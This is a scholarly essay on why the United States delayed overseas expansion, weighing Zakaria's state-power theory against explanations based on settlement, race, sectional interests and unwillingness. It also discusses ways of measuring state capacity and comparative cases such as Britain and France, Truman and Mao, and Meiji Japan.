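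Texas raises a different difficulty because the United States did not send the Americans who settled there. Mexico invited foreign settlers under land laws modeled partly on American ones, hoping to hold a sparsely populated province. The population grew from about 2,500 in 1821 to more than 40,000 in 1836, and most of the newcomers were Americans. Officials in Mexico City had little idea who was getting land, while local leaders made their own deals with American businessmen. In 1832 the government withdrew its northern garrisons to deal with a crisis in the capital, and it had settled no armed veterans there to replace them. By Frymer's count, only about 3,500 of the people in Texas were Mexican citizens by 1836. The rest helped the province break away from Mexico.

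Dearborn (2019), in *American Imperial Development*, highlights this contrast because the United States and Mexico used similar policies with opposite results. The central government controlled who received land in the United States but not in Mexico. So steering settlers takes some state power, in the form of surveyors, land offices, courts that uphold titles, and enough soldiers to remove at least some of the people who ignore the rules.

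The American government's control over settlers was far from complete. They constantly crossed the boundary line, and in 1830 Congress gave squatters a right to buy the public land they had occupied. In such cases the government followed the settlers. In the 1880s, by contrast, the army repeatedly removed would-be settlers from what became Oklahoma. When the government opened the land at noon on April 22, 1889, settlers claimed nearly 2 million acres in a day. This was expansion within the country's borders, not abroad, but it happened at the end of the decades in which presidents had struggled to get a coaling station.

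Settlement also explains why the United States did not take some territory. American troops held Mexico City in 1847, and some officials wanted much more of northern Mexico than they got. Frymer calculates that, counting Texas, the United States took more than half of Mexico's land but only about 1 percent of its people. Many members of Congress did not want large numbers of nonwhite citizens, and the government could not expect settlers to outnumber several million Mexicans. Frymer concludes that race limited American expansion more than weak institutions did. Richard Maass, another political scientist, finds a similar pattern in the territories that Americans refused.

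That conclusion directly challenges Zakaria's account of Santo Domingo, whose people were mostly Black or of mixed race. It fits 1898 less well, because the United States annexed Puerto Rico and the Philippines that year even though the Philippines had no prospect of a white majority.

### Whether the American state was weak

In a review of Frymer's book, Bateman calls it a myth that Americans spread across the continent without much direction from a central state. Several historians have gone further and disputed the idea that the nineteenth-century American state was weak. William Novak argued in a 2008 essay that scholars had looked for strength in the form of a European-style bureaucracy and, not finding one, missed a government that worked through law, local officials and private organizations. Novak's argument draws heavily on Michael Mann's idea of infrastructural power, or a state's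 reach into society.

Brian Balogh made a related argument in *A Government Out of Sight* (2009). He thinks the federal government was often most effective where citizens noticed it least, as when it carried the mail, distributed land or subsidized private companies. Max Edling argues that the framers of the Constitution designed a government that would cost little in peacetime but could tax and borrow heavily in an emergency. The war with Mexico is a good example, and it suggests that Polk's $30 million understates what his government could raise.

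Gerstle (2010), in *A State Both Strong and Weak*, accepts much of Novak's description but not his conclusion. Dividing authority among thousands of local governments helped the United States rule a huge territory, but it also let the states frustrate federal plans. Working through private companies had drawbacks too. The government wanted a transcontinental railroad, and the corporations that built it profited handsomely from the government's terms. Later in the century, business interests and party machines took so much public land and so many contracts for themselves that reformers spent decades trying to separate the state from these groups. Novak (2010), in *Long Live the Myth of the Weak State*, replied to Gerstle and two other critics.

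One of Gerstle's objections, particularly important for foreign policy, is that infrastructural power can't explain why one modern state became so powerful in the world if every successful modern state has it. A government may be very good at delivering letters and registering farms in Ohio and still be unable to maintain a fleet. Gerstle attributes the army's small size on the eve of the war with Spain to a deep American dislike of large professional armies.

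More recent scholars have mostly stopped trying to reach a single verdict on whether the early federal government was weak or strong. Frymer thinks it achieved a great deal through land policy but remained weak in other ways, and that the United States might have expanded much further with a larger army. Dearborn warns that histories stressing the early state's activity can make the whole century look the same and obscure the moments when the government changed. He suggests asking where a state has authority and how different groups experience it. The federal government might have seemed weak to a president trying to lease a harbor, but it would not have seemed weak to a Creek family facing removal in the 1830s.

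This view fits the evidence better than either extreme, but it makes Zakaria's theory harder to use. His theory requires the state to have been weak before the 1890s and stronger afterwards. If the state was strong at distributing land and weak at acquiring islands throughout the period, a single overall rating will be wrong about one of those abilities.

### Counting private effort

The settlers suggest adding a term to the earlier formula for usable power:

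Usable power = (resources × share extracted × share leaders can direct) + private effort the government can steer

In the worked example, Country A had usable power of 1 and Country B had 3.75. If A's government could steer private effort worth another 3 toward its aims, its total would rise to 4 and exceed B's, without more revenue or officials.

Governments can steer only effort that people are willing to make. Many families wanted a farm in Oregon, so free land was enough to get them to move there. Hardly anyone would have moved to Samoa to run a naval coaling station. The extra term could therefore be large for continental expansion and close to zero for a naval base, which would help explain why a government that settled Oregon couldn't get a treaty for St. Thomas ratified.

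Overseas, the government sometimes relied on bankers instead. Dearborn describes Colin Moore's finding that officials who wanted an American empire tried to avoid asking Congress for money. In the Dominican Republic, they arranged a private loan through Wall Street in exchange for effective control of the country's finances. This cost the Treasury little, but it depended on borrowers being able to repay. When these arrangements broke down during Woodrow Wilson's presidency, he sent troops instead.

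The extra term is also open to misuse. After any successful expansion, a historian can easily find some merchants or settlers who helped and credit the government with having steered them. By that reasoning, Texas would be a success for American state power, although Mexico had offered the settlers land. Private effort should count only if the government's policy changed what people did. The Florida settlers pass this test reasonably well, because they came for land that Congress had already offered.

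## Unable or unwilling: rival explanations of American restraint

In 1870 the Senate rejected a treaty to annex Santo Domingo, which President Ulysses Grant wanted. Zakaria takes refusals like this as signs of a weak state. But the Constitution gives senators the right to decide on treaties, and half of those voting thought this one was a bad idea. We could just as accurately say that the American government considered annexing Santo Domingo and decided against it.

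Whether the state was unable or unwilling depends partly on who belongs to it. Zakaria mostly uses "the state" to mean the president and his officials, so he treats a hostile Senate as a limit on what the state can do. If senators are part of the state too, a Senate vote against expansion was the state's own decision. If the country held back because presidents lacked power, it should have expanded once they gained it. But if the people entitled to decide did not want more territory, a stronger presidency should have made little difference until they changed their minds or lost the power to decide.

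### What a refusal can show

The reasons opponents of expansion gave are the obvious place to start. A senator who thinks the government too weak will say it can't pay for an island, defend it or govern it. One who doesn't want the island will say its people would make bad citizens, or that the country has no business there. Speeches are imperfect evidence, since a senator who doesn't want the island may talk about the debt because it sounds more respectable, but they are better evidence than the vote alone.

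Inexpensive opportunities to expand are useful evidence because expense does not explain why a government declined them. In 1877 a Samoan envoy came to Washington hoping for American protection. The Hayes administration declined and settled for the right to a coaling station. Congress did not force that decision, but officials may have expected the Senate to object, as Seward did with Cuba. Even a president's refusal can therefore reflect the Senate's power to block expansion.

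The size of the vote matters too. If most senators favor a treaty and it still fails, the two-thirds rule has blocked something both the president and the majority wanted.

| Proposal | Did the president want it? | Did most senators want it? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish islands, 1867–70 | Johnson did, Grant did not | No vote | The Senate committee, the House and Grant's indifference |
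| Santo Domingo, 1870 | Yes | No (28 to 28) | Half the Senate |
| Nicaragua canal, 1884–85 | Arthur did, Cleveland did not | Yes | The two-thirds rule, then Cleveland |
| Hawaii, 1893 | Harrison did, Cleveland did not | No vote | Cleveland |
| Hawaii, 1897 | Yes | Probably | The two-thirds rule |

The rule clearly blocked both a president and a majority in only two of these five cases, those of 1885 and 1897. Santo Domingo is borderline, but Congress also rejected the joint resolution that Grant suggested next. So in the years just after the Civil War, opponents probably had enough votes to win under any rule that gave Congress a say.

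### Maass and the cost of new citizens

In *The Picky Eagle*, Maass attributes American restraint almost entirely to unwillingness rather than inability. He examines 23 opportunities for annexation between 1775 and 1898 and argues that American leaders were selective from the start. Annexation brought land and resources, but also people, who could expect to become citizens and eventually elect two senators.

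Democracy made this prospect alarming because new voters could upset the balance of power in Congress. Most leaders were also xenophobic and regarded neighboring peoples as unfit for citizenship. Annexing their land meant either ruling them without representation, which was undemocratic, or accepting them as citizens. According to the University of Evansville's summary of Maass's book, American leaders often turned down even profitable territory to avoid this choice.

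The book's opening chapter, *The Limits of U.S. Territorial Expansion*, points out that American behavior was unusual. Most great powers tried to conquer population centers, whose workers they could tax and conscript. The United States preferred thinly settled land and expelled many of the people living there. It also lost interest in annexation as it grew stronger, whereas Robert Gilpin would expect a stronger state to seek more territory.

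Most scholars explain American restraint by looking for something that changed in the nineteenth century, such as industry or military technology. Maass thinks the cause was present all along. In his account, leaders considered each neighbor as the chance arose, rarely went back to one they had rejected, and eventually had none left that they wanted. If he is right, the quiet decades after 1865 were the end of a long selection process rather than a delay before expansion.

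Mexico is good evidence for him. In early 1848 an American army occupied Mexico City, so the government did not lack force. Yet the Senate voted 44 to 11 against an amendment by Jefferson Davis that would have taken several more northern provinces. Senator John Calhoun of South Carolina had already objected to absorbing Mexicans because "ours, sir, is the Government of a white race". Prejudice was not the only reason to stop, since ruling seven million Mexicans would also have been expensive and dangerous.

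Hawaii fits less easily, because the United States annexed it even though politicians openly called many of its people unfit for citizenship. In a speech in the Congressional Record for 1898, one opponent complained that members who wanted to keep out illiterate immigrants were ready to make citizens of a "heterogeneous mass" in the islands. He added that Daniel Webster, as Secretary of State, had declined Hawaii in 1852. At a Cato Institute forum (2020), Maass argued that Hawaii was an exception because its population was small and American businessmen largely controlled its government, so politicians thought they could Americanize the islands.

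Hawaii's small population can't fully explain why the United States annexed it but not Santo Domingo. Hawaii had about 109,000 people in 1896, and Grant told the Senate in 1870 that Santo Domingo probably had fewer than 120,000. The businessmen in Hawaii and the war in the Pacific are more plausible explanations. Domestic politics also complicated the annexation of Santo Domingo. Canto notes that both its supporters and its opponents saw it as part of Reconstruction.

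Prejudice alone also can't explain why American policy changed. Carl Schurz, a Republican senator from Missouri, opposed annexing Santo Domingo in 1871, arguing that tropical peoples could not sustain republican government. He made much the same argument against keeping the Philippines in 1899, but lost. Maass partly explains the change by arguing that until 1898 leaders refused to hold large territories permanently without offering them statehood. Once enough of them accepted colonies, xenophobia no longer ruled out the Philippines. But he still has to explain why they accepted colonies at that moment. Presidential power may be part of the reason, since McKinley had an army in Manila before senators could vote on the islands.

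Cuba shows that Maass and Zakaria are explaining different things. American troops governed the island from 1899 to 1902 and then left, as Congress had promised. Before leaving, the United States secured a right to intervene in Cuba and a claim to naval bases there. Maass would count this as a refusal because the United States did not annex Cuba, but it counts as expansion under Zakaria's definition.

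Maass is therefore much better at explaining why Americans did not want Cubans as fellow citizens than why Congress left the navy to decay or wouldn't pay for a coaling station in Samoa. But annexation is a large part of Zakaria's early evidence. Alan Ryan's Times Higher Education review also points out that a weak state can't explain why old American ambitions, such as uniting the whole continent under one government, came to seem absurd.

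### Economic and sectional interests

Politicians could also oppose annexing a territory because it would harm their region or its industries. In 1859 senators debated giving President James Buchanan $30 million toward the purchase of Cuba, where slavery was legal. Southern Democrats supported the bill and Northern Republicans consistently opposed it. Some Republicans said Cubans were unfit for self-government, but they also did not want to add another slave state.

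Kevin Narizny, a political scientist, applies this kind of reasoning to the years after 1865 in *The Political Economy of Grand Strategy* (2007), arguing that each party pursued the foreign policy that suited the economic sectors behind it. Republicans depended heavily on Northeastern manufacturers, who sought customers in Latin America and Asia, where warships and bases could help. Democrats depended on the South, which sold most of its exported cotton to Britain and the rest of Europe and had little to gain from colonies. Benjamin Fordham also links the Republicans' high tariffs to their interest in markets outside Europe.

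This explains the restraint of Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, better than state power does. Nobody prevented him from accepting the Nicaraguan canal treaty or annexing Hawaii. It also fits the 1898 House vote on Hawaii, when nearly all Republicans voted for annexation and most Democrats voted against it.

Santo Domingo is harder to explain this way, because most of the senators who defeated Grant's treaty belonged to his own party. Narizny could reply that American manufacturers exported little in 1870 and did not yet care about distant markets. That is plausible, but it means manufacturers' wishes changed at about the same time as presidents' powers, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two using the votes of the 1890s.

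### Restraint after the state grew stronger

If weak institutions had caused American restraint, that restraint should have faded as the federal government grew. Meiser, in *Power and Restraint*, studied 34 cases from 1898 to 1941 and found that the United States remained unusually restrained for a rising power. He argues that domestic institutions and political culture kept leaders from mobilizing the resources an expansionist strategy needed. Congress resisted presidents' ambitions, voters disliked European-style imperialism, and some presidents, such as Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt, disliked expansion themselves.

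Zakaria found that the United States took most of its opportunities to expand between 1889 and 1908. He and Meiser seem to contradict each other about the decade they both cover, mostly because Zakaria compares the United States with its own past, while Meiser compares it with other rising powers. Meiser also dates the start of the backlash against empire to 1899, almost as soon as the United States had one.

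Meiser attributes American restraint to both inability and unwillingness. Congress can limit an ambitious president by denying him money, while a president who dislikes expansion has other aims, however strong his government is. Wilson is an awkward example of such a president, since he sent troops into Mexico, Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Meiser's findings support Zakaria's view that institutions matter, but they count against the idea that the stronger state of the 1890s was enough to determine whether the United States would expand.

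Meiser also considers the restraints redundant, so if one failed, another could still stop a president. This makes it hard to judge how much a restraint mattered from what happened after it was removed. The annexation of Santo Domingo failed even after Charles Sumner lost his chairmanship, but Sumner may still have mattered. When two obstacles are each enough to block a proposal, removing either one doesn't change the outcome. A historian would have to find a case where all the restraints disappeared, and such cases are rare outside wartime.

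### The 1930s

Zakaria concedes that his theory explains the 1930s poorly. The American state was by any ordinary measure far stronger in that decade than in 1898. Federal revenue was about 7 percent of the economy in 1939, compared with less than 3 percent in 1890, and the government had roughly 950,000 civilian employees. In late 1938 a single federal jobs program, the Works Progress Administration, employed more than three million people, while the army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers. Roosevelt's government could raise money and organize people on a huge scale, and it used that ability at home.

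The United States was giving up some of its influence abroad. The last marines left Nicaragua in 1933 and Haiti in 1934. Congress promised the Philippines independence in 1934, partly because American farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar and coconut oil. Roosevelt signed a treaty that year giving up the right to intervene in Cuba, and the Senate approved it within days. The president and Congress agreed on these withdrawals, so a lack of presidential power can't explain them.

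Zakaria could point to other cases in which Roosevelt was weak. In January 1935 the Senate voted 52 to 36 to join the World Court, seven votes short of two-thirds. That August, Congress banned arms sales to all countries at war, although Roosevelt wanted the freedom to choose which side to punish. He had great power to direct resources to jobs and dams, but much less to direct them to foreign conflicts. This is a fair defense, but a measure of state power for foreign policy alone would depend heavily on what Congress and the public wanted.

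The American withdrawals began before the Depression, when the marines left the Dominican Republic in 1924 and the country's share of world manufacturing was near its peak. A classical realist might still say the Depression had weakened the country. By Paul Kennedy's figures, the American share fell from 43 percent in 1929 to 29 percent in 1938, but the United States was still the largest producer by a wide margin.

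Defensive realism explains the end of the decade better. After Germany defeated France in June 1940, Congress voted enormous sums for ships and aircraft and introduced the first peacetime draft. In September, Roosevelt traded fifty old destroyers for the use of British bases without asking Congress for a vote. The Constitution had not changed since 1935, but many more Americans now felt threatened.

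The historian John Thompson doubts that the United States was in much danger even then. According to Stephanson's review of his book *A Sense of Power* in New Left Review, Thompson argues that nobody could have invaded North America, that aircraft made attacks from the sea harder, and that the country was not really vulnerable until the mid-1950s. Thompson also rejects the idea that the economy needed expansion. Some industries had large interests abroad, but the economy as a whole came to depend less on foreign markets as the country industrialized. This is a problem for Narizny only if politicians put the interests of the whole economy ahead of those of the industries that supported them.

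Thompson agrees with Zakaria that the United States had much more power than it used, but he thinks this remained true until after 1945, except during the two world wars. He believes the means for a much larger policy were available, and the public sensibly saw little reason to use them. In 1913 the State Department had only 213 employees in Washington, and the army was barely a fifth the size of Bulgaria's. These figures could illustrate Zakaria's weak state, but the army grew from about 130,000 men to nearly four million in the nineteen months after the United States entered the First World War, which supports Thompson's view that the means were available.

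The government could obtain vast resources quickly once Congress and the public agreed, as it did in the war with Mexico. Thompson would call such a government strong but usually uninterested. Zakaria could reply that a government has only the power its society will let it use. That answer is reasonable, but it makes willingness part of state power, so the two are no longer rival explanations.

### Whether state power is a realist idea

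Legro and Moravcsik base their main objection on this difficulty. They see a risk of scoring cases to suit the theory, and they also think Zakaria lets so many domestic influences affect extraction that his concept has no boundary.

If a senator voted against annexing Santo Domingo because he did not want Black citizens, Maass would explain the vote by xenophobia, but Zakaria could say that the same prejudice lowered state power. He could do the same with Narizny's cotton exporters and Meiser's anti-imperialist voters, and so turn every rival explanation into support for his own. If anything that makes Americans refuse expansion counts as state weakness, the theory can explain any refusal and therefore has very little content. Ryan calls it a near-tautology.

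Legro and Moravcsik also argue that Zakaria's theory has become a liberal one. In international relations, a liberal theory explains foreign policy by what groups in society want and how institutions represent them. They say a realist theory should treat each state as a single rational actor, assume that states' aims are fixed and in conflict, and explain outcomes by material resources. It would then predict that states in similar positions "extract a similar proportion of domestic resources", but Zakaria starts by observing that the United States did not.

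They find this ironic because Zakaria had criticized Jack Snyder, a defensive realist, for a similar fault. Snyder attributed reckless expansion to the influence of small interest groups, and Zakaria complained that defensive realists were "using domestic politics to do all the work".

*Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?* (Feaver, Hellmann and colleagues, 2000) contains several replies. Jeffrey Taliaferro answered that realists don't deny that domestic politics influences foreign policy, only that it is the primary cause. Randall Schweller thought realists could include a state's capacity to mobilize resources in their theories, as long as this was consistent with their core assumptions. He also asked whether anyone cared about the label if the research was good. William Wohlforth pointed out that Kenneth Waltz, whom everybody considers a realist, had included "political stability and competence"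 among a state's capabilities.

Peter Feaver proposed a different criterion, that realism predicts trouble for states that ignore the realities of power. The United States fits this version poorly, since it neglected its influence abroad for decades after 1865 and still became richer and safer. Legro and Moravcsik replied to Feaver and colleagues that none of them had shown how the new realist explanations differed from liberal ones. They added that they objected only to calling a combination of theories realism, not to combining theories.

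Schweller is right that the label matters little for explaining why the United States waited. The missing boundary between state power and the rest of domestic politics matters much more. Taliaferro calls domestic politics a secondary cause, but that doesn't settle which parts of it count as state power.

### How far relative power sets the limits

Rose has a better defense, which is that relative power sets only the range of ambition open to a country, or what he calls the "envelope" of its foreign policy.

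On this account, material power helps explain expansion. In 1867 the United States was trying to buy Caribbean islands from Denmark. No reform of its government would have enabled Denmark to send sixteen battleships around the world, as Theodore Roosevelt did forty years later.

But an upper limit can't explain why a country stays far below it. The United States had the resources for a much larger foreign policy in both 1885 and 1935, so something else must explain why it did not have one. This is largely Legro and Moravcsik's point. Rose suggests that growing power helps explain even the ideas Americans held. For most of the nineteenth century they were content to set the world an example, and by Wilson's time many wanted to reform it. Yet the more modest attitude returned in the 1930s, when the country was richer than in Wilson's day.

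Rose also predicts that a country with a weak state will turn new power into influence more slowly or less directly. This could answer the objection if "weak" referred only to conditions that are the same for every proposal, such as the two-thirds majority every treaty needs, the government's revenue and the number of trained officials it has. A dislike of Black citizens counts against some proposals and not others, so it is part of what Americans wanted rather than a weakness of their state.

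Zakaria's theory would then be testable, but it would explain less. It would still account for the Senate's failure to approve the canal treaty in January 1885 and the Hawaiian treaty in 1897, and for some of the delay in building a navy. Santo Domingo, Cuba and most of the 1930s would need an explanation based mainly on what Americans were willing to do.

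## Measuring state power independently, and applying it to other countries

A historian who calls the American state of 1870 weak because it failed to annex Santo Domingo can't then use that weakness to explain the failure. Two reviewers think Zakaria's theory comes close to this kind of circular reasoning. Alan Ryan, in Times Higher Education, calls the theory nearly tautological. He summarizes it as the claim that resources support expansion only to the degree that the state can use them for it, and it is hard to imagine evidence against that claim. Amr Sabet, in his review of *From Wealth to Power*, thinks the argument "borders on the tautological" because, as he reads it, a country simply has to get organized at home before it can expand.

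Sabet's version is easier to answer, since countries can expand before they consolidate. The United States, for example, took California from Mexico thirteen years before its civil war. Ryan's version is nearly true by definition, but it may still be useful. It is also true by definition that nobody can spend more than they can raise, but a bank can still predict fairly well who will buy a house by checking its customers' incomes and savings. The reasoning would be circular if the bank judged their means by whether they had already bought one.

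A measure of state power therefore has to come from evidence other than expansion, such as taxes, staffing or votes on domestic bills, and preferably from an earlier date. It also has to differ from a measure of wealth, or a historian can't use it to tell whether state power or national power was the cause. It should also separate what a government can't do from what it doesn't want to do, which is the hardest requirement to meet. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, warn that judging a state by its effects on society risks confusing a decision not to use power with an inability to use it.

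### Tax revenue as a share of output

The simplest measure of state power is tax revenue divided by the country's output. Governments have kept tax records for centuries. Collecting taxes also takes officials, information and some power of enforcement, which a state can use for other purposes.

By this measure, though, the American state did not get stronger in the 1880s, when federal revenue stayed just under 3 percent of output. Either Zakaria is wrong about the timing, or the president gained more control over federal money without the government collecting a larger share of output, and the tax share doesn't measure that control.

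A low tax share can also be a choice. Hanson and Sigman point out that once a state is fairly capable, its level of taxation mostly reflects policy. The political scientist Alexander Lee gives the example of nineteenth-century Denmark in an article from the University of Rochester. The Danish government knew a lot about its people but made little use of the information for taxation, because it had no wars to fight and no welfare state to pay for. (Denmark did fight Prussia in 1848 and 1864, but it was at peace for most of the century.)

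The kind of tax matters as well. A government can collect tariffs by posting officials at a few ports, whereas an income tax requires records on millions of people. Rogers and Weller therefore propose measuring state capacity by the share of tax revenue that comes from income taxes. This may work well for modern countries, but in Zakaria's period it would wrongly rank Andrew Johnson's government above Theodore Roosevelt's, because the United States had an income tax in 1866, left over from the Civil War, and none in 1906.

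### Relative political capacity

Some economies are easier to tax than others. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tried to allow for this in *The War Ledger* (1980), where an appendix, *Index of Political Development*, compares the taxes a government collects with the taxes one would expect from an economy like its own. Scholars now call the result relative political capacity:

Relative political capacity = actual tax share ÷ predicted tax share

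The prediction comes from a regression, which estimates how tax shares usually vary with the features of an economy. Organski and Kugler used data for 1950 to 1975. Their main predictors were exports, farming and mining, each as a share of output. A larger farming share lowered the prediction because farming is hard to tax. A score of 1 means that a government collects about as much tax as predicted, and a score of 2 means that it collects twice as much as predicted.

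Suppose, with invented figures, that the regression gives this equation, in which every quantity is a percentage of output:

Predicted tax share = 15 + (0.1 × exports) − (0.2 × farming) + (0.4 × mining)

| | Trading country | Farming country |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | 30% | 10% |
| Farming | 10% | 40% |
| Mining | 5% | 0% |
| Predicted tax share | 18% | 8% |
| Actual tax share | 18% | 12% |
| Relative political capacity | 1.0 | 1.5 |

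The trading country's government takes a larger share of output, but the farming country's government scores higher because it collects more than expected from an economy that is hard to tax. Organski and Kugler proposed estimating a country's power by multiplying its output by its government's score. If the trading country's output were 100 and the farming country's 80, their estimated power would be 100 and 120.

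The score's accuracy depends on how much of the difference between predicted and actual taxes comes from politics. In the original study, the predictors explained about 60 percent of the variation in tax shares, and Organski and Kugler attributed the other 40 percent to politics. But that 40 percent also includes the effects of poor data and any economic differences they left out. Even the political part mixes the ability to tax with the willingness to tax. A country whose voters want low taxes may get the same score as one whose tax collectors take bribes.

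The prediction also depends on which countries are in the sample. When Organski and Kugler included China, North Vietnam and North Korea, the estimated effects of exports and mining reversed direction. They had to add a separate term for centrally planned economies to get sensible results.

Kugler and his later collaborators acknowledge another limitation in *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021). They say the relative score works for comparing Britain with Germany, whose economies are similar, but much less well for comparing the United States with China. They developed an absolute version, which estimates the most tax a country could feasibly collect and measures how close its government comes to that amount. They combine this measure with life expectancy to get a score between 0 and 1.

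Life expectancy is an odd thing to include in a measure of political power, and it may affect the results. When Fisunoglu and colleagues multiply output by the new score, China nearly equals the United States around 2019, partly because the American score fell faster after 2010. American life expectancy stalled in that decade, so some of the apparent loss of power may be worse health. When they use output alone, adjusted for price differences, China overtakes the United States in about 2015. On an older index that gives equal weight to military, demographic and economic strength, it does so in 1995.

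### Broader indices, and the missing measure of direction

Recent indices combine many kinds of evidence. Hanson and Sigman use 21 indicators of taxation, coercion (the ability to keep order and defend the country) and administration, covering 1960 to 2015. The indicators include the size of the armed forces, how often a government holds a census, and expert ratings of the bureaucracy. They treat state capacity as not directly observable and estimate the level that best accounts for all the indicators together.

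They also tried to estimate two or three separate dimensions of capacity, but only the single-dimension version gave consistent results. It seems that in modern countries, governments that tax well usually administer and police well too. But the American government of the 1880s had ample revenue and a weak navy, so a single score would hide the contrast that matters most to Zakaria's argument. The military indicators are also a problem because new battleships would raise the American score in the 1890s, while Zakaria counts the start of an ocean-going navy as expansion. The same ships would then count both as state power and as the expansion it is meant to explain.

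Hanson and Sigman's index also begins too late for his cases, as does the current relative political capacity dataset, which covers 1960 to 2018 (Fisunoglu and Kang, 2023, *Relative political capacity*). O'Reilly and Murphy's index does cover the nineteenth century (2022, *An Index Measuring State Capacity, 1789–2018*). It combines taxation, control of territory, the rule of law and the provision of public goods. But the rule of law can make it harder for a president to act alone, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the president has more freedom to act.

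The choice of index can change a study's conclusions. In *Measures of state capacity*, Andrea Vaccaro compared seven common measures and found that they correlate highly but are not interchangeable, because they disagree strongly about some countries. Hanson and Sigman found only a weak correlation between their index and another, relative political capacity.

All these measures capture extraction better than direction. Hanson and Sigman deliberately leave direction out because they regard a government's freedom from society as a feature of its political system, not its capacity. Their choice is reasonable for studying economic growth or civil war, but it removes half of Zakaria's concept of state power, including much of what he means by autonomy.

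The TransResearch Consortium's *Political performance measures* cover somewhat more than taxation. They include "reach", a government's ability to mobilize its population, and "allocation", which compares how a government divides its spending with the division that would maximize economic growth. Allocation is different from direction, since a dictator who put the whole budget into warships would have complete direction but a very low allocation score.

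The political scientist Witold Henisz's index of political constraints comes closer to measuring state power. It counts the branches of government that can veto a change in policy, and gives less weight to a branch that the executive's own party controls. But the Senate rejected Ulysses Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic in 1870, when Republicans held well over two-thirds of the seats and the index would count it as a weak check on him.

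For the American case, the best evidence of whether state power was rising or falling may be how often Congress gave presidents what they wanted on domestic matters. Rutherford Hayes's fight over the New York customs house had nothing to do with foreign policy, so his victory is fair evidence that the presidency was getting stronger. But success rates could mislead, because presidents who expect a refusal often don't ask, so a timid president could have a better record than an ambitious one.

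### Britain and France in the eighteenth century

In 1788 France had about three times as many people as Britain and roughly twice the output. The economic historian David Weir estimated that the French government collected 6.8 percent of output in taxes and the British government 12.4 percent. Debt payments took about 62 percent of French revenue and 56 percent of British revenue. Setting British output at 100 gives the following comparison:

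| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Share collected in taxes | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Tax revenue | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| Share of revenue spent on debt | 56% | 62% |
| Revenue left after debt payments | 5.5 | 5.2 |

France had twice Britain's output, but its government had only about a tenth more revenue, and slightly less after debt payments. The output ratio is uncertain and may be too high for 1788, since Angus Maddison's widely used estimates put the French economy at nearly twice the size of the British one in 1700 but about equal to it by 1820. A smaller French economy would mean that taxes took a higher share of French output, but it would hardly affect the revenue totals, which come from government accounts.

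Britain's debt was about 182 percent of its output and France's about 56 percent, yet the two governments spent similar shares of their revenue on debt. This was partly because lenders charged Britain much less, and partly because many French loans were life annuities, whose payments returned some of the principal along with the interest. Taxes as a share of output don't measure Britain's ability to borrow cheaply, which mattered greatly in wartime.

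The French king had more freedom than British ministers to choose a policy, but less ability to pay for it. He could go to war without asking an elected assembly, while British ministers could not safely do so because Parliament voted their money. But the *parlements*, the high courts that registered royal edicts, resisted new taxes, and in August 1788 the crown had to suspend some of its payments.

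The gap in tax shares was partly economic, because farming made up more of the French economy. Relative political capacity would therefore put the two governments closer together than the raw tax shares do. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), using a large set of European tax records, found that war, economic structure and political regime affected revenue in combination. Under the pressure of war, representative governments did well in commercial economies and authoritarian ones did well in rural economies. Britain clearly fits the first pattern, but France is harder to place because it was more rural than Britain and less rural than Prussia or Russia.

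British expansion fits the idea that state power matters more than wealth. In 1763 Britain took Canada from France and became the stronger power in India, despite having the smaller economy. But Britain was also an island, so it could spend heavily on its navy while France maintained a large army. France was also on the winning side in the American war that ended in 1783. Causation may also run the other way, since British taxes were only about 3 or 4 percent of output in the 1680s and the long wars against France did much to raise them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that wealth is a poor guide to what a government can spend, but weaker evidence that higher taxes caused British expansion.

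### The United States in 1947 and China in 1958

Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues (2020), in *Forum*, group Zakaria with Thomas Christensen and Jeffrey Taliaferro as scholars who explain foreign policy by a state's capacity to extract and mobilize resources. The three use similar concepts to explain different things.

Christensen defines national political power as leaders' ability to "mobilize their nation's human and material resources behind security policy initiatives", in a passage Rose quotes. He argues that American officials suddenly realized in 1947 how far Britain had declined. Harry Truman wanted an expensive program to contain the Soviet Union, but Republicans had just won both houses of Congress and wanted lower taxes. Truman won support by presenting the program as part of a worldwide struggle against communism. That framing made it hard to abandon Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists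 in the Chinese civil war, although many American officials expected them to lose.

Mao faced a similar problem in 1958, when he began the Great Leap Forward, a rapid industrialization drive that demanded punishing work from China's peasants. That August, his forces started shelling islands that the Nationalists held just off the coast. In Christensen's account, conflict with the United States helped Mao rally the public, even though the conflict served no pressing strategic purpose.

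Zakaria's theory predicts that leaders who can't extract enough resources from society will do less abroad, while Christensen's predicts that they may become more aggressive, because a popular quarrel in one place helps them raise resources for an unpopular policy in another. If Christensen is right, even a perfect measure of state power would not predict restraint unless one also knew whether a convenient enemy was available.

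Christensen's concept is open to the same charge of circularity if the only evidence of a leader's political weakness is that the leader picked a quarrel. The 1946 election provides separate evidence of Truman's weakness, but such evidence is harder to find for Mao. His government took grain and labor from the countryside on a vast scale, so any measure of extraction would probably rate it as strong. If Mao nevertheless lacked national political power, the concept must include public enthusiasm, which tax data don't measure.

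Christensen explains how countries mobilize against rivals, not why they expand. Truman's commitments in Europe count as expansion under Zakaria's broad definition, but Christensen asks how Truman got the country to pay for them. Rose notes that Christensen takes no position on whether growing power or growing threats usually make countries more active abroad.

### Meiji Japan and Qing China

*State building for future wars* (Taliaferro, 2006) argues that external vulnerability gives a government reason to copy the most successful states or find new ways of countering them. The government's state power, meaning its relative ability to extract and mobilize resources from society, then affects whether it copies others, innovates or carries on as before. The paper illustrates this model with six great powers over three centuries, including Britain, France and the United States.

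China and Japan responded differently to foreign military pressure. *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction* (Taliaferro, 2012) describes how China's Qing dynasty could not mobilize the resources to defend its empire in the Opium Wars against Britain and later France. Provincial leaders tried to reform the army and build an arms industry between 1862 and 1874, but they did not stop China's relative decline. In Japan, the arrival of Commodore Matthew Perry's American warships in 1853 helped discredit the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that had ruled for two and a half centuries. Samurai from two southwestern domains overthrew it in 1867–68, and the new Meiji government spent the next twenty years methodically copying European armies, institutions and technology.

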